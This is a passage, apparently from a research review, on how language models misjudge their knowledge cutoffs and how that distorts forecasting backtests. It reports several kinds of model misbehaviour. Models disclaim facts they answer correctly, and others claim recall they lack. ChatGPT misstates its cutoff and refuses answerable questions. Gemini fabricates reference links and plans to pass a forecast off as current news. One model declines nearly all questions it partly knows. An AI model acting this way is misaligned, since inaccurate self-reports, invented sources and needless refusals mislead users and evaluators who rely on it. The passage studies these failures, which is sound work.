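| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% | Near chance throughout | 2024 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% | Near chance throughout | 2024 |

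GPT-5 stops claiming knowledge in the quarter when its accuracy drops, which includes OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. For earlier quarters, however, it denies knowing many facts that it gets right. Llama 3.3 continues to claim knowledge of figures for seven quarters after its accuracy on them has fallen to chance. The Qwen models claim to know roughly 70% of the facts but do little better than guessing, so most of those claims are false recall.

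The exact quarters depend on the threshold, especially for GPT-4o. When Qian and colleagues lowered it from one half to one third, GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved by at most one quarter, and Llama's gap stayed at six or seven quarters.

Llama's seven quarters are also less surprising given its knowledge of the news, which lasted into 2023 in the tests by Pęzik and colleagues. GPT-4o's knowledge of the news also extended past the period for which it could recall exact figures. A model may recall that 2022 was a year of high inflation but not the figure for one month, which it may have lost or never learned. If it bases its claims on how familiar the period seems, they will extend past its recall of exact figures. This mechanism is only a guess, but the comparison does show that recall of exact figures can end well before the training data does.

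*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a second financial benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It uses 9,000 multiple-choice questions on Chinese and US markets, sorted by the month in which each fact became public. Claude Haiku 4.5 reaches its low level in February 2025 (an uncertain estimate), although Anthropic says its training data run to July 2025. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the date is March 2026 for questions about market movements and June 2026 for questions about industries and supply chains.

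Li and colleagues also define the boundary differently. They fit a line that is flat, then slopes down, then is flat again, and use the month at the bottom of the slope as the boundary. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the slope runs from November 2025 to June 2026. A halfway rule like FinDendro's would put the cutoff at about the end of February, close to OpenAI's stated date of 16 February, but the model had learned some facts from the following months. An evaluator who wants to exclude every outcome the model learned in training needs the June date.

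### Do the claims carry any information?

All six models are more accurate on the facts they claim to know than on the ones they say they don't know. This could reflect timing, because if a model claims to know old facts but not recent ones, its claims will look informative even if they are random within any given year. To control for this, Qian and colleagues computed the difference in accuracy within five-year blocks before 2021 and half-year blocks after that, then averaged the results.

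GPT-5's difference falls from 34 percentage points to 18 (95% interval 13 to 22), so timing accounted for about half of it. The difference is 39 points for GPT-4o, 28 for Llama 3.3, 10 for Qwen3.5-9B and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Only Qwen3-8B, at 6 points, has an interval that includes zero. The claims are therefore informative, GPT-4o's most of all. Llama claims to know far too much overall, but it still tends to claim the right facts.

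### Correcting for lucky guesses

Setting GPT-5's 76% accuracy beside its 38% claim rate suggests that it knows twice as much as it admits. But a model that knows nothing would still get 27% right. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k) × c, where c is chance, and solving for k gives

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

For GPT-5 this is (0.76 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.67, so on this estimate it knows about 67% of the controlled facts.

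The comparison is also flawed because the two percentages come from different sets of facts. Accuracy covers the 1,340 controlled facts, whereas the claim rate covers all 2,226. Qian and colleagues don't report a claim rate for the controlled facts alone, but other figures in the paper are enough to calculate it. GPT-5 disclaims 46% of the 1,109 controlled facts up to its effective cutoff and all 231 after it, or about 741 of 1,340, so it claims to know the other 45%. The rates for the other three large models can be calculated the same way.

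| Model | Correct | Known, after correcting for guesses | Claims to know, all facts | Claims to know, controlled facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 38% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 28% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 20% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 14% | 69% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 12% | 71% | – |

After both corrections, GPT-5 is the only model that clearly understates what it knows, whereas the paper's headline finding is that most frontier models do. GPT-5's gap shrinks from 38 points to 22. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o claim to know about as many facts as they do know. Llama 3.3 claims to know more than twice as many as it does, and its error grows from five points to 30.

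A model can claim to know the right number of facts but be wrong about which ones it knows. With the same correction, DeepSeek-V3.2 knows about 52% of the facts it claims to know and 29% of those it says it doesn't. It makes many errors of both kinds, claiming facts it doesn't know and disclaiming facts it does, and they happen to cancel in the total.

The correction is itself crude, because it assumes that a model either knows a figure or guesses blindly. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 says "I do not know this value" about Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then picks the correct price, $55.51. The wrong options differ from the right one by roughly a typical monthly change or more, so a model that vaguely remembers Intel trading in the mid-$50s could well find the answer and still be right to say that it doesn't know the exact price.

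The results for different kinds of fact support this reading. The gap is widest for share prices, where GPT-5 gets 59% right but claims to know 5%, and GPT-4o gets 33% right but claims to know none. (After correcting for the 25% expected from guessing, these accuracies correspond to about 45% and 11% known.) Interest-rate decisions can't be half-remembered in the same way, and for them the models' claims never fall more than 4 points below their accuracy. Whether a model is honest when it claims not to know a price hardly matters for a backtest, because even a vague memory of how the price moved gives away most of what the model was supposed to forecast.

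A model can also guess better than chance without remembering the outcome. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a model might extend a trend, and their controls rule out only the simplest strategy, which is repeating the last value. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of when models decline to answer, reports a clear case outside finance. Without a search tool, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19.8% on questions about pages that were all newer than its stated cutoff. *DeclineCraft* attributes this to correct guesses from older, more general knowledge of the subject. The model's own accuracy on facts from after its effective cutoff is therefore a better baseline than random choice.

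### Keeping only the questions a model disclaims

Qian and colleagues then applied the filter an evaluator would use. They dropped every controlled fact that a model claimed to know and measured the model's accuracy on the rest, separately for facts from before and after its effective cutoff. If the filter worked, the two accuracies would be about the same. The last column below shows an estimate of how many of the remaining answers came from memory, using the same formula as before but with accuracy after the cutoff in place of chance.

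| Model | Facts up to the cutoff that pass the filter | Correct on these | Correct on disclaimed facts after the cutoff | Estimated share remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% of 1,109 | 75% | 33% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% of 1,109 | 53% | 34% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 60% of 925 | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% of 711 | 31% | 27% | 5% |

The filter is largely ineffective for GPT-5. It drops more than half the facts but lowers accuracy up to the cutoff only from about 86% to 75%. GPT-5 disclaims knowledge of the remaining 510 or so facts, but by this estimate it can recall about 320 of them. A backtest that relied on the model's disclaimers would count these cases of hidden recall as forecasts.

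The filter works much better for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The differences of 5 and 4 points are small enough to be noise with this many facts. But Llama labels so many facts as known that the filter removes more than three quarters of the set, including many facts Llama couldn't have answered. An evaluator would also need to know in advance whether the filter works for their model, which requires measuring the model's accuracy on dated facts. With those measurements, they can choose a test period directly and don't need the filter.

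One limitation is that the claim and the answer come from separate conversations, each run once. If a model denies knowing Intel's price in response to the recall prompt but gets it right in response to the value prompt, rerunning the recall prompt might have produced a different claim. However, the paper also gives examples in which the denial and the correct answer appear in the same reply, including Intel's price, Chevron's price in January 2006, and the average yen–dollar exchange rate in February 2024.

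### What a declared date does to the claims

Before asking for June 2023 inflation, the fourth prompt tells the model to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and to answer as it would on that date. Compared with the same prediction prompt without a date, GPT-5's claims to know the outcome drop from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy goes from 76% to 75%.

| Model | Claims to know, without date → with date | Accuracy, without date → with date |
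|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63% → 53% | 31% → 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68% → 45% | 38% → 41% |

The drop in claims isn't dishonest in itself, because nobody knew the June figure on 31 May and a model that follows the instruction has to choose "I do not know the outcome". But the model follows only that part of the instruction, and the value it picks still benefits from what it learned later. DeepSeek-V3.2 doesn't follow even that part, since it claims to know more outcomes once it has a date.

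GPT-5 labels 99% of its answers about facts up to its effective cutoff as predictions, and gets 82% of those right. On later facts, which it has to forecast, its accuracy is 39%. Llama 3.3 labels all its answers about earlier facts as predictions and gets 51% right, compared with 29% on later facts. In a backtest, the higher accuracy on earlier facts would look like forecasting skill.

This test covered only one short instruction on multiple-choice questions, but it shows that the instruction can change the label on an answer without changing the answer. The label therefore can't be used to check whether the instruction worked.

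Qian and colleagues also tried small models trained only on text from before a fixed year, but these scored near chance on facts from every period.

### Does offering "I don't know" create disclaimers?

Even when the prompt contains no date, its wording affects how much a model claims to know. GPT-4o claims to know 20% of the facts when asked to recall them and 33% when asked to predict them. Llama's claims rise from 48% to 63%, while GPT-5's hardly change. One likely reason is that only the recall prompt includes an explicit instruction to choose "I do not know" if the model doesn't know.

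In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect with logic puzzles. Three models had to say whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. When "Unknown" was available as a third option, they chose it 34.5% of the time, although every conclusion was either true or false. Ling and colleagues then repeated the declined puzzles without the third option, and the models got about 66% right. Random guessing would get 50%, so by the same correction for guessing, the models could solve about a third of the puzzles they had declined. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect.

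On ordinary four-option questions, the extra option made little difference. FinDendro's prompts are closer to these than to true-or-false puzzles, so the problem may affect its results less. Still, the options themselves could trigger some of GPT-5's disclaimers. If so, a model answering in its own words might disclaim more or fewer facts. Qian and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

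Newer models can decline to answer far more often. Li and colleagues asked five of them 1,800 financial questions about January to September 2026, once with four options and once with "I don't know" as a fifth. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose "I don't know" 96.4% of the time and was right on 98.4% of the questions it did answer. With only the four options, it got 53.8% right. After correction for chance (25%), this means that it knew about 38% of the facts, but it answered fewer than 4% of the questions when it could decline.

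Many of those refusals were justified, since a third of the questions concern the months after June 2026, when the model's measured knowledge ends. But that can't explain the whole gap, because the other four models don't show it to the same degree. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 12.6% of the questions and knew about 22%, while the related GPT-5.6 Terra answered 36.3% and knew about 17%. As in FinDendro, after correcting for guesses, one model claims to know far less than it does, and the others are roughly right or claim too much.

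### Elections and other news

All this evidence concerns financial figures, whereas most forecasting test questions are about events such as the Eastmere vote. FinDendro's interest-rate decisions are the nearest equivalent, because they also have a few distinct outcomes and make the news. For those decisions, the models' claims come fairly close to their accuracy. That is mildly encouraging, though few local referendums get as much coverage as Federal Reserve decisions.

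In the news benchmark of Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.7% of the questions about events up to February 2023 and 46.8% of those about events between then and December 2024. If refusals scored zero, its attempted answers averaged about 1.75 out of 2 in both periods, so its average score fell only because it refused more often. The model may have known less about the later period and correctly recognised this, or it may have refused questions it could have answered. Pęzik and colleagues didn't ask the refused questions again, so their data fit either explanation.

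Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, let models refuse general factual questions, then required them to answer the ones they had refused. From the counts of refusals and errors, they estimated a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to get it wrong. An index of 1 means that the questions a model is more likely to get wrong are always the ones it is more likely to refuse, and 0 means that it refuses at random.

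The index measures whether a model refuses the right questions, separately from how often it refuses. When Pan and colleagues prompted models to be more or less cautious, refusal rates changed a great deal, while the index usually changed much less. Across 16 models, they conclude that even accurate ones refuse unreliably, and that a model's family predicts the index better than its size does. If the same is true of dated events, an evaluator could easily prompt a model to say more often that it doesn't know an outcome, but this would usually do little to help it pick out the outcomes it doesn't know.

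On general knowledge, however, models more often guess than under-claim. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report for a family of Arabic-centric models, measures how often a model abstains when it can't give the right answer. Most of the open models used for comparison, and two of the three frontier models, almost always guessed instead. The Jais models score near the top on this measure, which their developers chose. GPT-5's reluctance to claim it knows a share price may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat an election. Settling this would require FinDendro's paired questions about dated news events, which none of these studies used.

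## Questions wrongly treated as settled or as unknowable

FinDendro's multiple-choice prompts let a model be wrong about what it knows in only a few ways, but an ordinary forecasting question allows more. Suppose a model's training data end in August 2025, and an evaluator asks it in October 2026 whether Eastmere's voters approved the tram line on 7 December 2025. The model has no record of the vote, so the useful answer is a forecast. Instead it may make up a result, decline to answer because the date is after its cutoff, default to 0.5 or "probably not", or treat the evaluator's date as fiction. Some of these mistakes are much worse than others, and a mixture of them can be undetectable from the score.

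### Outdated answers and invented ones

When a model recalls something false, it is often an outdated fact. If Eastmere elected a new mayor in early 2026, the model will probably name the previous one, who was in office when its training data ended. Because that answer used to be correct, the error is harder to spot than a made-up answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when they should. It combines more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, and for many of them the right response is to say that no definite answer is possible. One dataset, FreshQA, covers facts that change. Kirichenko and colleagues count a FreshQA question as unanswerable if its answer has changed since the latest knowledge cutoff among their models. On FreshQA, the models that gave more correct answers also tended to decline fewer of the questions they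 should have declined. This may be because a model that has read more nearly always has some answer available.

Reasoning training didn't help either. Kirichenko and colleagues tested two models fine-tuned to reason at length, and abstention was 24% lower on average than in versions without this training. The reasoning models often gave a definite final answer even when their written reasoning contained doubts. The average covers all kinds of unanswerable questions, including ones with missing details or a false premise, so the figure for outdated facts alone could be different. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite tendency in the FinCutBench tests, where it declined more than 96% of the questions when given the option.

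A model can also invent the evidence for an answer. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reports that Gemini offered to add references for some statements about a war, but it made up the links and none of them worked. The model's explanation was that it had treated 2026 as the future. The ordinary Gemini website gave the same user several current links. The explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model produced it after the fact and models also invent references about older events.

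### Refusing a question the model can answer

*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) reproduces two ChatGPT conversations from 8 November 2023 that show the opposite mistake. In one, ChatGPT gives its cutoff as September 2021 and then won't answer a question about 2022. In the other, the user starts a new chat with a question about 2022, and ChatGPT answers correctly. Pratt and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the training data extended past the date ChatGPT gave.

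The model told the user the wrong cutoff date, then apparently stuck to that date and withheld an answer it could have given. An evaluator who begins a test by asking the model for its cutoff might cause the same problem, though the evidence for this is only two conversations.

Van Adrichem and colleagues mention refusals caused by a misjudged cutoff among the harms of a flawed sense of the current time. In *AbstentionBench*, however, models that declined a question were usually right to, so Kirichenko and colleagues concentrated on questions that models should have declined but answered. The benchmark isn't very good at detecting ChatGPT's mistake, because only one of its six categories deals with recent events. It also uses a single date for all models. If a fact changed after an old model's cutoff but before the newest model's, the question counts as answerable for both, and the old model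 loses marks for correctly declining it.

A refusal has no Brier score, so the evaluator has to decide how to handle it. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compares ways of combining several outputs from a model for each question. One method records "unclear" with a confidence of 0.5 if no output contains a yes or a no, so the 0.5 comes from the evaluator's software rather than the model.

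An evaluator could also drop the questions a model declines, but this rewards the model for declining hard ones. Suppose a model would average a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.10 on five easy questions and 0.30 on five hard ones. It would score 0.20 if it answered all ten. If it declines the hard ones, it scores 0.10 when the evaluator drops them and 0.175 when the evaluator counts each as a forecast of 0.5.

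### The lean towards "no"

Some models default to "probably not" instead of a probability of 0.5. Pratt and colleagues documented this in PaLM 2, a Google model. They chose it because its pre-training ended in July 2022, long enough ago for many later events to have resolved. They had to get that date from the model's engineers. The questions came from GleanGen, an internal prediction market where more than 2,000 Google employees bet with virtual money. Pratt and colleagues put the date 1 August 2022 in the prompt and compared PaLM 2's forecasts with the market's on 78 questions that were open that day.

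| | Market | PaLM 2, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all events | 0.133 | 0.122 |
| Brier score, events that happened | 0.259 | 0.341 |
| Brier score, events that didn't happen | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| Average of the two rows above | 0.175 | 0.196 |
| Average probability | 0.33 | 0.25 |

PaLM 2 beat the market with a plain prompt. Prompts that copied the methods of good human forecasters, such as starting from base rates or arguing both sides, all scored worse than the plain one. Pratt and colleagues suspected that the plain prompt did well only because it produced low probabilities and most of the events didn't happen.

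As a check, the questions were also reversed, so that "Candidate A becomes president" became "Candidate A does not become president". The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. PaLM 2 gave the events an average probability of 0.25 and their opposites 0.60, a total of about 0.86, so it leaned towards "no" regardless of the wording.

The other evidence is weaker. The scores imply that about a quarter of the 78 events happened, so PaLM 2's average forecast of 0.25 was about right and the market's 0.33 was too high. PaLM 2's lean toward low forecasts probably helped on these questions, but it can't explain the whole result. Answering 0.25 every time would score about 0.19, which is worse than PaLM 2 did, so the model also distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

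Pratt and colleagues based part of their case on the fourth row of the table, which they call the weighted Brier score. It gives equal weight to the events that happened and the events that didn't, and the market scores better on it. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, it isn't a proper scoring rule. A forecaster with no information does best on it by answering 0.5, even if only a quarter of the events happen, so it favours whoever gives the higher probabilities.

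A misjudged cutoff could cause a similar lean by another route. Suppose that a model would give Eastmere's tram line a probability of 0.7, but takes the vote to be over and its training data to cover it. It finds no memory of a result. If an approval would have left a memory 60% of the time (years of construction news follow) and a rejection only 20% of the time, then the lack of a memory is evidence of rejection:

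P(approved | no memory) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.54

This reasoning is sound if the training data run past December 2025. If the data end in August, the model could not have learned the result either way, so the estimate should stay at 0.7. PaLM 2's lean probably has a different cause, since its prompt described the events as still to come.

### Models that dispute the year

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) describes how the model, with web search switched off, disputed that the year was 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, when the model saw the date for itself, it reported "a massive case of temporal shock".

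A model can still doubt that recent events are real after searching for them. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 post by Jeff Kaufman, collects examples from Gemini 3 Pro. When Kaufman asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered correctly, but the reasoning it displayed had considered whether its search results from 2026 were satire or came from an alternate reality. When he asked about the leading language models, it took real products such as GPT-5.2 to be speculation about the future. In another case, the prompt gave the current date as 12 February 2026, and the model treated this as further evidence that somebody was testing it with an invented scenario.

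Other users describe similar behaviour. In the post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer describes asking the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. The model's reasoning described 2025 as the date in "a purely fictional scenario". In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users of the previous version complain that it treats newer facts as typing errors. One says that while they were troubleshooting a computer network, the model kept attributing the problem to a supposedly wrong system date.

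Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro Preview. If the model believes the year is 2024, it is nearly right about when its training data ends but wrong to treat that date as the present. A search result about an event in 2026 then seems to it more like a hoax or a test than real news.

The most worrying of Kaufman's examples for forecasting is his question about the most surprising events of 2026 so far. The model's reasoning ended with a plan to write a "future forecast" and present it as current news. A reader couldn't tell such a forecast from a report, and any event in it that hadn't happened would be a false recall. A model could also make the reverse error and give too little weight to real news that it found while preparing a forecast.

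None of these reports measured a probability, so the size of the effect on forecasts is unknown. Kaufman says that Gemini nearly always reaches a reasonable answer eventually, and that the problem mainly wastes time and tokens. The frequency is also hard to judge because people tend to post the funny failures, and the reasoning that Google displays is a summary, so its wording may not be the model's own. Other developers' models may have less reason to dispute the date. Simon Willison (2025) found that OpenAI sends GPT-5 the current date in a hidden prompt, even when a developer supplies their own system prompt. Kaufman's example with the date in the prompt suggests that this doesn't always prevent the problem.

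### What each mistake costs

Suppose that a model answers p to many questions of one kind, and that a fraction q of the events happen. Its expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the expected score for answering q. The second is the penalty for giving any other answer, and it grows with the square of the error.

| Mistake | Probability given | Events that happen | Expected score | Score for an honest answer |
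|---|---|---|---|---|
| False recall | 0.97 | 70% | 0.283 | 0.21 |
| Retreat to 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Taking a lack of memory as evidence of "no" | 0.54 | 70% | 0.236 | 0.21 |

In the first row, the model gives near-certain answers about results it doesn't know, and it is right 70% of the time. It still does worse than a model that always answers 0.5, because answering 0.97 beats answering 0.5 only if more than 73.5% of the events happen. If half of them happen, answering 0.97 gives a Brier score of 0.47.

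A forecast of 0.5 always gets a Brier score of 0.25, but it uses none of the information the model has about the question. This loses the most on questions with a fairly clear answer, such as those in the second row. A calibration check won't reveal the problem if half the events in the test happen.

### Do false memories go with bad forecasts?

By this arithmetic, a false memory should usually do more damage than an admitted gap. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, found such a pattern, although their evidence has problems. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market whose prices serve as the crowd's probabilities. One set has 1,300 questions that closed in 2023 or 2024, and the other has 1,350 open questions that close in September 2026 or later.

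For the closed questions, the model was instructed to answer from memory if it really remembered the event, and to list details that would confirm this. Otherwise, it was to say that it didn't remember and give an estimate. A remembered outcome scored 0 if it was wrong, 0.5 if it was right but included factual errors, and 1 if everything was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked these answers with web search. The models reported no memory of the event for 21% to 33% of the questions, although all the events were at least a year old.

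Bhaskara and colleagues then asked whether a model's memory of similar events predicts how well it does on a question. For each question they found the ten closed questions with the most similar wording, leaving out any that belonged to the same event. For the Eastmere vote, these might be other transport referendums. The average of a model's memory scores on the ten is its local recall. They fitted

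loss = β × local recall + (model effect) + (question effect) + error

The model effect accounts for some models being better overall, and the question effect accounts for some questions being harder. This leaves a comparison of models on the same question. If β is negative, a model that remembers the neighbouring events better than others also has a lower loss.

Another version of the regression replaced local recall with the shares of the ten neighbours that the model remembered wrongly, correctly or not at all. The three coefficients are measured relative to neighbours that the model remembered partly correctly.

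| What predicts the loss | Coefficient (standard error) | Loss measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Local recall, closed questions | −0.065 (0.023) | Outcomes |
| Local recall, open questions | −0.028 (0.011) | Market prices |
| Share of neighbours remembered wrongly | 0.200 (0.055) | Not stated clearly |
| Share with no memory | 0.066 (0.032) | Not stated clearly |
| Share remembered correctly | 0.015 (0.030) | Not stated clearly |

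The paper calls the loss in the last three rows a Brier loss, which would require outcomes, but its conclusion refers to disagreement with the market. In either case, replacing a partly correct memory of one of the ten neighbours with a wrong one is associated with a loss about 0.02 higher, compared with about 0.007 higher for replacing it with no memory at all. The paper bases its main claim, that false memories do more harm than missing ones, on this difference.

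The gap is less certain than it looks from the two numbers. Their 95% intervals overlap (roughly 0.09 to 0.31 for wrong memories and 0.00 to 0.13 for missing ones), and the paper reports no test of the difference. The paper also labels any wrongly remembered outcome "confident", whatever probability the model gave. The models were less confident in these cases than when they remembered correctly.

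The paper's main text describes the result for closed questions as loss on events after the cutoff, but the appendix shows that the questions are the closed ones from 2023 and 2024. A model may therefore remember the answer to a question that the analysis treats as a forecast. The coefficient of −0.065 shows that models that remember similar events well also do well on an event they may remember, which is unsurprising and isn't a finding about forecasting.

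The open questions avoid this problem, because nobody knew their outcomes when the models answered. But their loss is the squared distance from the market price, which penalizes a model for disagreeing with the market even if the model is right. The association also depends on which loss is used. With a logarithmic loss instead of a squared one, the coefficient is −0.061 (standard error 0.070), which is indistinguishable from zero.

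Some of the paper's numbers don't fit together. The analysis of open questions covers 1,897 of them, although the dataset has only 1,350. An appendix also splits each model's Brier score into parts by a standard identity:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. For Claude Opus 4.7, the parts are 0.010, 0.003 and 0.211, which give 0.218, but the reported score is 0.102. The other three models show a similar mismatch. This is a reason to wait for a replication, though it doesn't show that the regressions are wrong.

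Even with correct numbers, the study could only show an association. A model that has read little about transport referendums may misremember past ones and forecast new ones badly, without either problem causing the other. Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge this, but they still recommend reducing false memories over adding knowledge. In their favour, the association disappeared when they replaced the ten neighbours with random questions, the least similar ones, or questions from other subjects, so the cause, whatever it is, seems to be specific to the subject. However, the questions weren't a random sample, and each model answered each question only once.

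The cutoffs in the paper are also doubtful. It lists "early 2025" for both Claude models and puts the earliest closing date of the open questions about 20 months later. Anthropic says Sonnet 4.6's training data run to January 2026, which leaves a gap of only about seven months. Early 2025 would also give Opus 4.7 an earlier cutoff than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, whose training data run to August 2025. Google's January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro Preview does fit the paper's "early 2025" for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later cutoffs can't have exposed the models to any outcomes, but they could still have affected the distance from market prices, because later training text may include what bettors were saying about the same questions.

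### Mistakes that cancel out

So far each mistake has had a test to itself, but a real backtest can contain several at once. Suppose that a model remembers the outcomes of a fifth of the questions and scores 0.02 on them, and that it scores 0.24 on the rest, where it has to forecast. Its total is

0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.196

This model forecasts barely better than one that always answers 0.5, but hidden recall lets it beat a model that recalls nothing and scores 0.22 by forecasting every question. We also can't tell from the total score how many outcomes the model recalled. A model that recalled 40% of them could score 0.313 on the rest, much worse than always answering 0.5, and still get the same 0.196 overall.

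Hidden recall lowers the score and false recall raises it, so the two can offset each other. Suppose a test has two equal-sized groups of questions, and the model answers 0.7 to all of them. In the first group, it partly recalls the real outcomes but hedges because it was prompted for a forecast, and 95% of the events happened. In the second, it recalls false outcomes, and only 45% of the events happened. Across both groups, 70% of the events happened, which matches the model's answers.

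| Group | Probability given | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden recall | 0.7 | 95% | 0.11 |
| False recall | 0.7 | 45% | 0.31 |
| Both together | 0.7 | 70% | 0.21 |

The model assigns every event a probability of 0.7, and 70% of the events happen, so it looks perfectly calibrated over the whole test. Its Brier score of 0.21 is also what a forecaster would expect from correctly giving 0.7 to events that each had a 70% chance. Neither measure shows the evaluator that the model is badly underconfident on half the questions and badly overconfident on the other half.

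Splitting the questions by date would expose the problem if all the remembered events came before the model's effective cutoff and all the others after it. But the two groups usually overlap in time, because the effective cutoff differs between subjects. If remembered events made up 80% of the earlier period and 20% of the later one, the events would happen 85% of the time in the earlier period and 55% in the later one. The evaluator would still see a difference, but it would be smaller and would take more questions to distinguish from chance.

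The apparent calibration also wouldn't carry over to new events. Suppose the evaluator trusts the result and asks the model about next month's events, which can't be in its training data. If it still answers 0.7 and 45% of the events happen, as in the false-recall group, its Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.31.

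## What a date or cutoff stated in the prompt does

An evaluator can cause some of these mistakes by putting a date in the prompt. One version of the Eastmere question is "Today is 1 November 2025. Your knowledge cutoff is August 2025. Will Eastmere's voters approve the tram line on 7 December 2025?" Today's date, the cutoff and the date of the vote can each change the answer, even though the evaluator hasn't told the model to ignore what it has learned, as they would with an as-of instruction.

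### A cutoff that the prompt asserts

GPT-4o normally replies that it has no information about events after October 2023, but Paleka and colleagues got it to describe a later event by stating a later cutoff in the system prompt. They asked when Joe Biden met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2023. Given only the question, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When its cutoff was given as November 2023, it correctly replied that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco.

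Nobody announced the meeting until 8 November, so if the model remembered it, its training data ran past its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues say they can't confirm this. The press was already discussing a possible visit by Xi in October, so the model could have guessed the date. The reply fits either explanation, since it calls the meeting "planned" in one sentence and reports it as fact in the next. The new prompt may also have made guessing easier, because a model with data up to November 2023 has more reason to assume the meeting took place.

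The model gave an answer instead of a denial when the prompt stated the new cutoff, but one example isn't enough to tell whether it remembered the answer or made up one that happened to be right. An evaluator could find out by asking about a November event that nobody foresaw and about a meeting that never took place. If the model also confirmed the invented meeting, the stated cutoff would have made it more willing to claim knowledge without helping it recall any.

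A cutoff stated in the prompt could also distort a forecasting test. If the stated cutoff is too early, the model may deny knowing outcomes that still influence its estimate. If it is too late, the model may treat having no memory of an event as evidence that it didn't happen, as in the earlier Eastmere calculation.

### Attaching a date to economic data

The date of an event tells a model when something happens, but it can also act as a cue for everything the model has read about that period. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, measured this by giving 15 models the same economic data with different dates attached. The data are 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy from January 2005 to June 2026, each limited to figures published by that month. For every snapshot, the model writes eight short trading hypotheses and gives each a direction, such as bearish if it expects a fall. The snapshots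 come in four versions:

| Version | What the model sees besides the economic data |
|---|---|
| Date shown | The date and background details that could identify it |
| Date only | The date, without those details |
| Date masked | Neither |
| Wrong date | A date 66 months away from the true one |

Jia compares how often a model is bearish in crisis months and in calm ones. The 11 crisis months come from the 2008–09 financial crisis, the start of the pandemic in 2020 and the falling markets of 2022. The 36 calm months are every month of 2013, 2014 and 2017.

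gap = share of bearish calls in crisis months − share in calm months

A model with no memory of 2008 could still have a gap, because economic figures look worse in a crisis. The trigger effect is the part that the date adds:

trigger = gap (date only) − gap (date masked)

Suppose that, with the date masked, 55% of a model's calls are bearish in crisis months and 45% in calm months. When the date is shown, the figures are 80% and 45%. The gap grows from 10 points to 35, so the trigger effect is 25 points. The economic data are identical in both versions, so the difference must come from the date.

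The transplant effect uses the wrongly dated snapshots. Jia sorts the same answers twice, once by the date on the label and once by the month the data really came from:

transplant = gap (sorted by label) − gap (sorted by true month)

If a model responds to the data, its bearish calls cluster on snapshots from real crisis months, and the transplant effect is negative. The effect is positive if the model responds to the date label instead, because its bearish calls then cluster on snapshots labeled with a crisis date, whatever month the data come from.

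| Model | Generation | Trigger (points) | Transplant (points) | Measured cutoff | Stated cutoff used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 21.5 | 16.1 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 32.6 | 45.0 | October 2025 | January 2026 |
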